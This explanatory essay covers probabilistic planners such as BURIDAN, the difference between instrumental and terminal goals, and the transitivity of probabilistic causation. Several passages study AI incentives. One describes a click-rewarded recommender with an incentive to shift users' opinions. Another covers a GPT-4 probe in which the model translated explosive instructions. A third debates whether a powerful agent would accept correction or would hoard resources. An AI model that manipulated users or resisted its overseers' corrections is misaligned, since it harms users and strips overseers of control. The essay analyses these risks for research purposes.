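The robot processes the widget correctly with probability 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97. The plan also needs the paint to work, which has probability 0.95, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, and C-BURIDAN returns it. In the introductions to both papers, Draper and colleagues give the plan's success probability as 0.97, which leaves out the chance that the paint fails. Their later calculation of 0.9215 includes it.

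Bayes' rule gives the probability that a widget is blemished after an "ok" report:

P(blemished | ok) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041

Since the flawed widgets are exactly the blemished ones at this point, the probability of a flaw is also 0.041. After a "bad" report it is 1. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each report occurs, is still 0.3, because the inspection doesn't make flaws any rarer. Inspecting makes the plan more likely to succeed because the robot can now treat the two groups of widgets differently.

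The inspection has to come before the painting because paint covers a blemish but doesn't repair the flaw. If the robot paints first and the paint works, no widget has a visible blemish, so the sensor always reports "ok" and the robot ships flawed widgets too. If the paint fails, the sensor will probably detect the blemish on a flawed widget, but the plan has already failed because the widget isn't painted. The plan therefore succeeds only if the widget is sound and the paint works, which has probability 0.665. Inspecting after a single attempt at painting doesn't raise that probability, even though the sensor is as accurate as before.

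C-BURIDAN orders the steps correctly by handling threats as it usually does. When it adds the inspection, the triggers of the inspection's consequences become subgoals, including ⟨blemished, inspect⟩. It links this subgoal to the starting state, in which the widget may be blemished. Painting threatens this link because it could remove the blemish before the inspection, so C-BURIDAN puts the inspection before the painting.

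### Information as a subgoal

An inspection has conditions like any other step, so an agent may have subgoals whose only purpose is to help it find something out. In Draper and colleagues' example, the robot could also detect blemishes by taking a flash photograph. If the battery is charged, the photograph shows with certainty whether there is a blemish. If the robot used the photograph instead of the inspection, it would always process the widget correctly, and the plan would succeed with probability 0.95. A charged battery would then be a subgoal, although it does nothing to the widget. Taking the photograph also lights up the room and drains the battery, and either effect could threaten another part of a plan.

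Information has value here only if a later step depends on it, as with the doctor who treats only severe cases. A mechanic's inspection would not make a good purchase more likely if the buyer would buy the car whatever the mechanic found.

A subgoal can also depend on what the agent learns. Suppose the robot needs a box to ship a widget. Branching puts a condition on shipping but not on fetching the box, so the robot would fetch one even for a widget it was about to reject. C-BURIDAN can avoid this by passing the context of "ship" back along the causal link to the step that fetches the box, so that the robot fetches one only after an "ok" report.

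The definition of a subgoal fits information-gathering steps less well than other steps. The inspection's triggers include both "blemished" and "not blemished", so C-BURIDAN adopts both ⟨blemished, inspect⟩ and ⟨not blemished, inspect⟩ as subgoals. The robot has no reason to want either to be more likely. It needs blemishes to keep matching flaws until it has inspected the widget, but a subgoal pairs a single proposition with a step, so it can't express a relation between two propositions.

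To see the difference in a constructed example, suppose the robot could blemish every widget by scratching it before inspection. This would support the first subgoal as strongly as possible. But the sensor would report "bad" for 90% of the sound widgets, and the robot would reject them. It would process a widget correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the whole plan would succeed with probability 0.34 × 0.95 = 0.323, down from 0.9215.

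The word "might" in the definition allows for such cases. A subgoal identifies a possible source of improvement, but the planner has to assess the whole plan to determine whether a particular change improves it. The list of subgoals doesn't connect flaws with blemishes, so C-BURIDAN accounts for their match only during assessment, when it works out what would happen from each possible starting state. This shows that a "bad" report tends to come before a successful rejection.

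### Supporting a subgoal more than once

One causal link is enough for each subgoal when actions always work, but a second may help when they can fail. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (Onder, Whelan and Li, 2006) gives the example of a student who needs one letter of recommendation for an application. Each professor has an 80% chance of sending a letter on time, and the student would discover that a letter was missing too late to ask anyone else. Asking two professors at the outset raises the probability of having a letter from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

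Extra support for a subgoal can also come from actions that each achieve it from a different possible starting state. In another of Kushmerick and colleagues' test problems, one of two packages contains a bomb, with equal probability. Dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb, but each dunking has a 5% chance of clogging the toilet, which the robot also has to avoid. If the robot dunks one package, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If it dunks both, it certainly defuses the bomb, and the toilet stays clear with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, just above the required 0.9.

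In other cases a second attempt adds nothing. Suppose a car starts only when its battery is charged, and always does then, but the driver doesn't know whether the battery is charged. If the first turn of the key doesn't start the car, a second won't either, because both depend on the same battery. A planner that counted causal links would treat this case like the two letters of recommendation. To distinguish them, it has to trace each link back to its sources, which is why BURIDAN assesses the plan as a whole. The calculation for repeated painting also assumes that the attempts fail independently, so it would overestimate the chance of success if something like damp weather spoiled them all.

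### Why there may be no best plan

With enough repetition, the widget plan can get as close to certain success as one likes. Suppose that the robot inspects the widget m times before painting and rejects it if any report is "bad", and that it then makes n attempts at painting. If all the errors are independent, it succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.3 × 0.1ᵐ) × (1 − 0.05ⁿ)

The probability of success is 0.9215 with one inspection and one attempt at painting, and about 0.9945 with two of each. Every further step raises it, but it never reaches 1, so no finite plan of this kind has the greatest probability of success. Draper and colleagues give this as a reason for accepting any plan that is likely enough to succeed.

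The problem disappears if the number of steps is limited or each step has a cost. In a constructed example, success is worth 100, each attempt at painting costs 1, and the robot inspects the widget once. A second attempt raises the success probability by about 0.046, which is worth 4.6. A third raises it by only 0.0023, which is worth 0.23, so the robot should stop at two. C-BURIDAN would accept a single attempt because it does not represent costs. Draper and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their way of describing actions.

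There may be no plan that meets the required probability of success. If BURIDAN had only the painting, shipping and notifying steps and needed a success probability of 0.7, it could keep adding painting attempts forever. Kushmerick and colleagues were unsure whether any algorithm could always recognise such cases. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that none can, and that the corresponding approximation problems are also undecidable (*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, 1999).

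### How far the method scales

Draper and colleagues state that C-BURIDAN "can solve only very small problems". They give two main reasons. The planner has to consider supporting each subgoal several times, whereas a classical planner would stop at one link. It also has to decide when to branch and which observations to use.

BURIDAN assessed 119 candidate plans to find the three-step plan for drying the gripper, painting the block and picking it up, and 239 to find the two-step plan with the bomb. Kushmerick and colleagues also tried an assessment method that counts only the ways of succeeding recorded in a plan's causal links. This took slightly less time per plan on the gripper problem, but it underestimated good plans that were missing some links, so BURIDAN went on refining plans that were already good enough. The number of plans it assessed rose to 4,756 for the gripper and 24,420 for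 the bomb. They warn against reading too much into these tests, which were small and used only a simple rule to decide which plans to look at first.

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* finds that its worst-case lower bounds apply to BURIDAN too. Onder and colleagues tried to guide the search better in Probapop, a later planner built on BURIDAN's algorithm. Probapop first looks for a complete plan, using estimates of how many more actions each unfinished plan needs. It then tries to improve that plan by reopening only the subgoals that aren't already certain, whereas BURIDAN reopens all of them. Even so, Probapop attempted only 4 of the 24 problems in a 2004 planning competition. Onder and colleagues attribute this partly to their implementation, and the competition's problems were designed for planners that can observe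 the results of their actions.

Larger gains came from planners that search forward from the starting state. Domshlak and Hoffmann (2007) report in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* that planners that work without observations had progressed from plans of 5 to 10 steps, in problems with about 20 states, to plans of 15 to 20 steps, in problems with about 100. Their planner, Probabilistic-FF, found 100-step plans in problems with billions of states. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the earlier planners also gave guarantees about plan length. Probabilistic-FF still did badly on one group of delivery problems, apparently because it couldn't judge how many times to repeat an unreliable action early in a plan to make the goal likely enough at the end.

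## How instrumental goals differ from terminal goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or subgoal, because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a person in debt might want a qualification to get a better-paid job, and the job to repay a loan. If the lender cancelled the loan, the person would lose that reason to get the qualification.

### Value that depends on consequences

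Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defines a subgoal as an event that an agent tries to bring about to achieve some other goal. His essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate, which is sold at a supermarket a mile away. Driving there requires getting into the car, which requires opening the car door, which requires the keys. The person pockets the keys, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza.

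The news removes the reason for every step in the chain, even though the keys still open the car and the person still wants chocolate. For a fixed utility function, instrumental value therefore depends entirely on what the agent believes about cause and effect. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wants to give their sister penicillin because they expect it to cure her pneumonia. If they came to believe that it causes pneumonia, they would want to keep it away from her.

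The basic expected utility calculation goes straight from acts to outcomes, so it contains no instrumental values. They appear once the agent represents the events in between. If some state B tends to lead to C however the agent achieves B, the agent can first settle on B and then look for ways to reach it. Yudkowsky regards this as a computational shortcut, which the agent should drop when B wouldn't lead to C. Being inside the car normally helps someone get to the supermarket, but not if they got in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

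Other consequences can outweigh a terminal goal. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister's life would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her sibling would then withhold the penicillin, though her life would still have terminal value, because the utility of saving her includes both her recovery and the loss of the Earth, and the loss outweighs her recovery.

### Counting the same good twice

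Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that the sum of the instrumental values of all the events in a causal graph is not meaningful, because it may count the same value more than once. This can change a decision. In a constructed version of the chocolate example, getting chocolate is worth 10. Driving to the supermarket succeeds with probability 0.9 and ordering a pizza with probability 0.95, so their expected utilities are 9 and 9.5, and the person should order the pizza.

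Suppose the planner also credits each intermediate event with the expected utility it leads to. Driving involves two such events, getting into the car and arriving at the supermarket, while ordering involves only one, placing the order. The scores are then

Driving: 9 + 9 + 9 = 27

Ordering: 9.5 + 9.5 = 19

and the planner drives. Describing the drive in more detail would raise its score further, although it would make chocolate no more likely. Haddawy and Hanks's utility function avoids this error because only top-level goals have terms in it.

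The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* notes that the same thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value. Someone might enjoy studying and also need the qualification. The utility function then includes a term for the enjoyment, while the causal model accounts for the effect on income, so each good is counted once.

Agents can confuse instrumental goals with terminal ones. *P₂B*, an essay on planning, describes an instrumental goal as a way of passing the buck, usually to one's future self, who will be better placed to reach the terminal goal. Agents also replace parts of their planning with rules of thumb, and the essay warns that they may end up pursuing something like money as a terminal goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a similar problem in reward functions, which often combine what people ultimately want with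 their beliefs about how to get it.

### Subgoals and foreseen side effects

A plan usually has effects that the agent foresees but doesn't pursue. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They tell the two effects apart by asking whether Bob would still start the fire if one of them were guaranteed anyway. He would have no reason to if the insurance money were guaranteed, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. He therefore intends the payment but not the damage to the car.

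In the formal definition, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. It intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies this condition. In words, once Y is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good as what the agent actually did.

The definition uses a set because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating yields 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated, keeping the money would yield only 4. If she were guaranteed any two, it would yield 8, more than donating would. Any two benefits therefore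 form a smallest sufficient set, and Alice intends all three because each belongs to such a set. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because any sufficient set that includes the newsletter would still be sufficient without it.

The full definition also fixes each outcome only in the circumstances where the agent intended it. A spy may signal to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. If the signal fails and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy hasn't intentionally caused that.

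Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask a related question: through which variables can a decision affect the agent's utility? They say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

Here pa is what the agent observes before deciding. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d, while the actual decision kept its other effects.

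A constructed extension of Bob's case shows how the two definitions differ. Bob has no use for the garage, but his uninsured bicycle is inside it. The graph has three paths from his decision:

- fire → garage destroyed → insurance paid → Bob's utility
- fire → bicycle destroyed → Bob's utility
- fire → Alice's car destroyed

Bob values the insurance at 100 and the loss of the bicycle at −30, so starting the fire yields 70 and not starting it yields 0.

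| Event | Utility with no fire, if the event happens anyway | Does Bob intend it? | Utility with a fire, if the event doesn't happen | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage destroyed | 100 | Yes | −30 | Yes |
| Insurance paid | 100 | Yes | −30 | Yes |
| Bicycle destroyed | −30 | No | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car destroyed | 0 | No | 70 | No |

Bob intends an event if the number in the second column is at least 70. There is a control incentive if the number in the fourth column is not 70.

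The definitions give the same result for the garage, which is a means to the payment, and for Alice's car, which has no effect on Bob's utility. They differ on the bicycle. Bob would rather keep it, so he has a reason to control what happens to it, and he would move it out before the fire if he could. A planner that treated every variable with a control incentive as a subgoal, without checking which value of the variable helps, could end up trying to destroy the bicycle.

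Both definitions have the same graphical test. X can be intended, or have a control incentive, only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. If a graph has such a path, some functions and probabilities will produce the intention or the incentive, but others may not. Everitt and colleagues note that the graph also can't show how strong an incentive is.

The path has to start at the decision. Bob would like to set the insurer's payout rate, but the fire doesn't affect it, so he has no control incentive there. Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, and those opinions influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change them. If its reward instead comes from a separate model's prediction of what the original user would click on, the path through opinions disappears.

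Ward and colleagues take intention to depend on the agent's own causal model. In an example they borrow from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis doesn't intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

They propose inferring intentions without access to such a model by fixing an outcome and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, the player should collect a coin, which is normally at the far end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end even when experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, which suggests that it never intended to get the coin.

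The test is less reliable when fixing the outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive in English, may instead have changed what GPT-4 took the instructions to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

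### Wentworth and Lorell's argument

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that subgoals, unlike terminal goals, also come with an implicit constraint not to ruin what the rest of the plan needs. Suppose that someone's only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts. But when they are fetching cocoa powder for the cake, they do care about not melting the oven or breaking the eggs, because they still need both.

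In the second example, a chef's terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, and baking a cake is a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what future customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or ruin tools. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so the chef should also put the eggs back where those chefs will look for them.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument has four steps:

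1. Subgoals come with limits on how much damage an agent may do to other subgoals while pursuing them.
2. Many different top-level goals share these limits, because they need the same things. In the restaurant, these are clean plates, counter space and money.
3. An agent that respected the shared limits everywhere would be broadly corrigible, meaning open to correction and unlikely to get in other agents' way.
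4. Such an agent might not need a terminal goal at all.

They present this as a research direction, and say that the precise form of the limits remains to be worked out.

### Where the limits come from

The best way to achieve an instrumental goal can make the terminal goal less likely. Suppose a baker needs cocoa and eggs to make a cake. If the baker walks to the shop, there is a 90% chance of getting cocoa before it closes. Rushing raises this to 98%, but carries a 30% chance of knocking the eggs off the counter, with no time to replace them. If getting cocoa were the terminal goal, the baker should rush. But rushing lowers the chance of making the cake from 90% to 68.6% (0.98 × 0.7), so the baker should walk.

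The same calculation shows that the limit exists only because the cake needs eggs. If the recipe had no eggs, the baker should rush. Like instrumental value, the limit depends on the expected consequences.

An agent pursuing an instrumental goal has reason to avoid obstructing other subgoals, but it can still obstruct them when the benefit outweighs the damage. One commenter gives the example of a restaurant that closes for renovation, which stops every chef from cooking for a while but may still be good for the restaurant. A fixed rule against obstructing other subgoals would forbid the closure.

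Max Harms, who has written at length about corrigibility, wrote the main critique of the post. In the discussion, he distinguished two ways of protecting a terminal goal. An agent can check each action against the terminal goal, which takes a lot of computation when many subgoals are under way at once, or it can restrict itself to local, reversible changes. The restrictions take less computation, but he thinks they are usually either too easy to get around or so strict that the agent can hardly act.

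Another commenter suggested replacing fixed limits with prices. An agent could run an imaginary market in which each subgoal pays for the iron ore, machine time or floor space it takes from the others. One of the post's authors accepted this as a version of the same idea and said they hadn't particularly expected hard limits. With prices, the renovation could go ahead if its benefits made up for the lost cooking. Harms replied that some losses, such as damage to a reputation, may be too hard to price. The prices also depend on the agent's terminal goal, which determines how much each resource is worth.

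### Whose subgoals share the limits

The second step extends the argument beyond a single top-level goal. Harms objects that the other chefs are working towards the same end. Two agents who know they share a goal will want to coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, so the restaurant example may illustrate the effects of shared goals rather than anything specific to subgoals.

He also predicts that an agent that cared only about generally useful resources would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and he asks whether it would let him spend the money in its pocket. If the agent guards its resources to do its work, everyone else may be left with little. The post answers that the agent would build such things only where this didn't interfere with most other subgoals, and would leave the results for others to use.

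The limits also depend on whose goals the agent counts. A commenter points out that the chefs' rules do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another commenter recalls a friend playing loud music on a camping trip. The rest of the group thought it disturbed nobody, but the commenter worried about the animals asleep in the trees. The chefs leave the counters clear because they all use them, but an agent has no such reason to protect things that only the cockroaches or the animals in the trees need.

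Conflict is an even harder case because, in war or law enforcement, one side's subgoal may be to make the other side's subgoal fail, so no set of limits could protect both. Even without open conflict, an agent powerful enough to achieve its goals without help would lose its practical reason to leave others' plans intact.

### From limits to corrigibility

Harms accepts part of the third step. An agent that sets up a process to pursue a subgoal needs to be able to change or stop it, so there is pressure to make the process corrigible. But he compares such a process to a limb and says the important question is whether people can build an AI that keeps behaving like a limb once it is far more powerful than its supervisors.

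He adds that the restaurant story leaves out the owner. The chefs' subgoals serve the restaurant because the owner directs the work and can change it. A chef could also reliably keep the counters clear for others and still refuse to abandon a dish when the owner asked. Wentworth and Lorell can infer corrigibility from shared limits only if most goals also require accepting correction. This is plausible for chefs who share a goal with the owner, but less plausible for an agent whose goal the owner wants to replace.

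### Goals without a terminal goal

The fourth step raises the question of what an agent with only instrumental goals would be trying to achieve. A commenter on the post draws each goal as a node in a graph, with an arrow to every goal it serves. Terminal goals are the nodes with no outgoing arrows. If there are finitely many goals and each has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads back to a goal already visited, so the graph contains a cycle. In the simplest case, the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A.

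The commenter's example is a video game in which players kill monsters to gain experience and want experience to kill monsters. For human players, the loop presumably serves some further desire, such as a sense of achievement, but an artificial agent's goals might consist entirely of such loops.

A cycle cannot supply the missing value. As a constructed example, suppose that A leads to B with probability 0.9, that B leads to A with probability 0.8, and that each has value only through the other. Then

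v(A) = 0.9 × v(B) and v(B) = 0.8 × v(A), so v(A) = 0.72 × v(A)

and both values must be zero. If both links were certain, the equations would require only that the two values be equal, and any number would do. In neither case does the causal model give the agent a reason to start.

Wentworth and Lorell could avoid this by making a weaker claim. They suggest making the top-level goal the same kind of thing as a subgoal, which could mean a goal that has built-in limits but is still valued for its own sake. A sympathetic commenter reads the proposal in roughly this way, as a way of specifying the top-level goal less precisely. That would be useful if most of the benefit came from the limits the goal shares with subgoals, but the agent would still have a terminal goal.

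### Managed and unmanaged goals

Some critics think the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. One compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are hard to replace because plants could hardly do without them and later genes have evolved to work with them, but evolution doesn't preserve them for their own sake. On this view, goals also differ in how much they influence other goals and how easily the agent could replace them, and strategies can gradually become values. A defender of the distinction replies that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach for their health would stop if they learned it was unhealthy, whereas someone who simply likes it might carry on.

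A related proposal replaces terminal and instrumental goals with unmanaged and managed ones. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee, and sets up a process to get it. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent chooses tea instead, it doesn't want the coffee process to keep pushing it towards a café or to sabotage the tea. To prevent this, the agent manages the process by restricting what it may consider, monitoring it, and keeping the power to change it or shut it down. An unmanaged goal has no such supervision. Under this proposal, goals can be managed to different degrees, and an agent could instead rely on processes it trusts to cooperate. Close management seems to weaken the managed processes, according to the proposal, but the only evidence offered is personal observation.

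The proposal describes a real problem about who controls the pursuit of a goal, whereas the older distinction is about where the goal's value comes from. An employee under close supervision can still care about the work for its own sake. The person who wanted chocolate didn't need to manage the subgoal of driving, because it lapsed as soon as they worked out the consequences again. An agent needs to manage a subgoal when it hands it to a person, a program or a habit that will keep pursuing it without repeating that calculation.

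## When a change in probability carries along a causal path

Someone who plans by subgoals usually reasons one link at a time. For example, enrolling on a course makes a better-paid job more likely, and a better-paid job makes the person more likely to clear their debt. If the course affects the debt only through the job, then enrolling also makes clearing the debt more likely. But this isn't guaranteed if the course also affects the debt in other ways, such as through tuition fees.

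### One path: the effects multiply

Call the action A, the intermediate event B and the goal C. Suppose that B either happens or doesn't, that A affects C only through B, and that nothing else influences both B and C. For a given value of B, doing A then makes no difference to C, so

P(C | do(A)) = P(B | do(A)) × P(C | B) + [1 − P(B | do(A))] × P(C | not B)

The same equation holds with "not A" in place of A. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

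P(C | do(A)) − P(C | do(not A)) = [P(B | do(A)) − P(B | do(not A))] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

The total effect is the product of the effects on the two links, so if both are positive, the total is positive too.

As a constructed example, suppose the course is free and enrolling raises the chance of a better-paid job from 0.3 to 0.8. With the job, the person has a 0.9 chance of clearing the debt within ten years, and without it, a 0.5 chance. Enrolling then raises the chance of clearing the debt from 0.62 to 0.82. This increase of 0.2 is the product of enrolling's effect on the chance of getting the job (0.5) and the job's effect on the chance of clearing the debt (0.4).

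The rule also accounts for BURIDAN's gain from drying its gripper. Drying raised the chance of a dry gripper by 0.24, and a dry gripper raised the chance of a successful pickup by 0.45. The product of these increases is 0.108, which equals the difference between the success probabilities of the plans with and without drying, 0.923 and 0.815.

Longer chains have more factors to multiply. No factor can be larger than 1, so the total effect is never larger than the effect of the weakest link. Five links that each have an effect of 0.5 together raise the chance of reaching the goal by only about 0.03, even though each step looks worthwhile on its own.

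The rule also limits what any action can achieve through a particular subgoal. Getting the job for certain would raise the chance of clearing the debt from 0.62 to 0.9, so no action that works only through the job can raise it by more than 0.28. If a gain of 0.28 wouldn't justify such an action, the planner can reject it without estimating how likely it is to lead to the job.

The condition that nothing else influences both B and C is easy to overlook. Suppose that half the students on a course are school-leavers and half are experienced workers. The course raises the school-leavers' chance of getting a qualification by 0.6. The experienced workers would get the qualification anyway, so the course doesn't change their chance. Employers want both experience and the qualification, so having the qualification raises an experienced worker's chance of a job by 0.5 but doesn't change a school-leaver's.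 On average, the course raises the chance of a qualification by 0.3, and the qualification raises the chance of a job by 0.25. Multiplying these averages gives 0.075, but the course doesn't improve anyone's chance of a job. The planner has to multiply within each group and then take the average.

### A second path can reverse the result

Now suppose the course charges tuition, which lowers the chance of clearing the debt by 0.3 whether or not the person gets the job.

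| | Debt cleared, with the job | Debt cleared, without the job | Debt cleared, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't enrol | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Enrols, free course | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Enrols, paid course | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

The paid course raises the chance of getting the job by as much as the free one, and the job still raises the chance of clearing the debt by 0.4. But enrolling in the paid course lowers the chance of clearing the debt from 0.62 to 0.52, because the path through tuition lowers it by 0.3 and the path through the job raises it by only 0.2. If tuition lowered the chance by less than 0.2, enrolling would help.

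A planner can check for this problem by looking in the causal graph for a path from the action to the goal that doesn't pass through the subgoal. If there is one, the planner can't evaluate the action by its effect on the subgoal alone.

### The debate over transitivity

Philosophers encountered the same problem when they tried to define causation in terms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* gives a definition by Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes. One event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and no other event, at the same time or earlier, "screens off" the connection. The second condition excludes spurious correlations, such as that between a barometer reading and a storm. Raising probability is not transitive in general. As the paid course shows, A can make B more likely, and B can make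 C more likely, without A making C more likely.

Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity*, proved a sufficient condition for causal chains to be transitive. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, explain, the condition is that B screens A off from C:

P(C | A, B) = P(C | B) and P(C | A, not B) = P(C | not B)

Once someone knows whether B happened, learning whether A happened gives them no more information about C. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that Reichenbach already knew this condition was enough, since his posthumous book *The Direction of Time* contains a formula equivalent to the product rule.

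Suppes in 1986 and William Roche in 2012 showed that a weaker condition is also sufficient. A may affect C directly, provided that it doesn't make C less likely either when B happens or when it doesn't. Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain why this works using an identity that they adapt from Tomoji Shogenji:

P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = D₁ + D₀ + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

where

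D₁ = [P(C | A, B) − P(C | not A, B)] × P(B | A) × P(B | not A) / P(B)

and D₀ is the same expression with "not B" in place of B. The two D terms measure what A does to C while B stays the same. Screening off makes both of them zero, and the Suppes–Roche condition prevents either from being negative. In both cases, the whole sum is positive if A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely.

For the paid course, if half of the people enrol at random, D₁ is −0.131, D₀ is −0.093 and the last term is 0.124, for a total of −0.1. The last term is smaller than the 0.2 calculated earlier because the identity uses observed probabilities. People with better jobs are more likely to have paid tuition, so the job appears to raise the chance of clearing the debt by only about 0.25.

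Atkinson and Peijnenburg weaken the condition further. One D term may be negative if the other makes up for it, and in the weakest versions the two together may cancel almost all of the last term. These versions cover more cases but save a planner little work, since checking them takes nearly the same calculation as finding the total effect directly.

Under screening off, C is never more likely given A than given B. Under the weaker condition it can be, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg show with haemophilia in the British royal family. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had the disease, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If Alice is a carrier, Rupert has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. If all we know is that Leopold has it, Alice must be either a carrier or, much less probably, a haemophiliac herself, in which case Rupert would certainly have the disease. His chance is therefore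 slightly above 50%. This happens because "not a carrier" covers both women without the gene and women with the disease. Describing an intermediate event too coarsely can thus hide part of an action's effect.

A chain can also satisfy the requirements for transitivity without being causal. Atkinson and Peijnenburg mention data on keyhole and open surgery for kidney stones. Patients who had keyhole surgery were more likely to have small stones, operations on small stones were more likely to succeed, and keyhole surgery had the higher overall success rate (83% against 78%). But open surgery had the higher success rate on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Choosing an operation doesn't change the size of the stone. If size is the only thing that influenced both the choice and the result, a planner that treated "keyhole surgery, small stone, success" as a causal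 chain would pick the worse operation.

### Reasoning with signs alone

A planner often knows the direction of an effect but not its size. Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks are causal graphs for such cases. Each arrow has a sign instead of a table of probabilities: + if raising the cause tends to raise the effect, − if raising the cause tends to lower the effect, 0 if it makes no difference, and ? if the direction is unknown or varies.

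Signs multiply along a path and add across separate paths:

| Two signs | Along one path | Across two paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| + and ? | ? | ? |

Two negative links therefore make a positive path. For example, a vaccine makes infection less likely, and infection makes a worker less likely to be at work, so by this path the vaccine makes the worker more likely to be there. *Transitivity and partial screening off* likewise notes that, under screening off, positive probabilistic support is transitive but negative support is not.

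The free course has a single path with two positive links, so the planner can tell that it helps without estimating any numbers. Tuition adds a negative path, which makes the result undetermined, because the same signs would describe a course whose tuition lowered the chance of clearing the debt by 0.1, and that course would be worth taking. Signs can therefore settle some choices with little work and show which others need numbers. However, an undetermined sign usually stays undetermined further along the path, so signs may settle very little in a large graph with many opposing effects.

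When a variable has more than two values, "tends to raise" needs a precise definition. Wellman's rules rest on first-order stochastic dominance. One probability distribution for X dominates another if, for every value x,

P₁(X ≥ x) ≥ P₂(X ≥ x)

An arrow from A to B is positive if, whenever B's other direct causes are held fixed, B's distribution under a higher value of A dominates its distribution under a lower one. For yes-or-no variables, this means that A never makes B less likely.

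Raising the average value of B is not enough, as another constructed example shows. A person with a middling salary is considering a job at a start-up that will pay either a low salary, with probability 0.4, or a high one, with probability 0.6. If the three salaries count as 0, 1 and 2, the move raises the average from 1 to 1.2. The chance of clearing the debt is 0.1 on a low salary, 0.8 on a middling one and 0.9 on a high one, so a higher salary always helps. But the move lowers the chance of clearing the debt from 0.8 to

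0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

The chance of earning at least a middling salary falls from 1 to 0.6, so the new distribution doesn't dominate the old one. If it did, A would only shift probability from lower salaries to higher ones, which couldn't make C less likely.

The definition allows an effect of zero, so a chain of positive signs guarantees only that the action does no harm through that path. For example, extra study might turn a likely fail into a pass when employers hire only people with distinctions. Both links are positive, but the study does not change the chance of getting a job.

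### The likeliest path and the total probability

A planner can also search for the path, or sequence of outcomes, that is most likely to end at the goal. Here, a path is one complete way events could unfold, not a chain of arrows in a causal graph. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

Search programs are usually better at adding costs than at multiplying probabilities. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a planner can give each outcome a cost of −log p, where p is its probability, and find the most probable path by looking for the lowest total cost. Jiménez, Coles and Smith use this method in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*. In one of their problems, a robot arm picks up a block successfully with probability 0.75, so that outcome has a cost of −ln 0.75,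 or about 0.288.

Jiménez and colleagues describe this as minimising the product of the failure probabilities, but that is a different criterion and a bad one. Consider two plans, each with two steps that both have to work. If the steps fail with probabilities 0.01 and 0.9, the product is 0.009 and the plan succeeds 9.9% of the time. If each step fails with probability 0.1, the product is slightly higher, at 0.01, but the plan succeeds 81% of the time. Minimising the product would select the first plan, although the second has the lower total logarithmic cost and is more likely to succeed.

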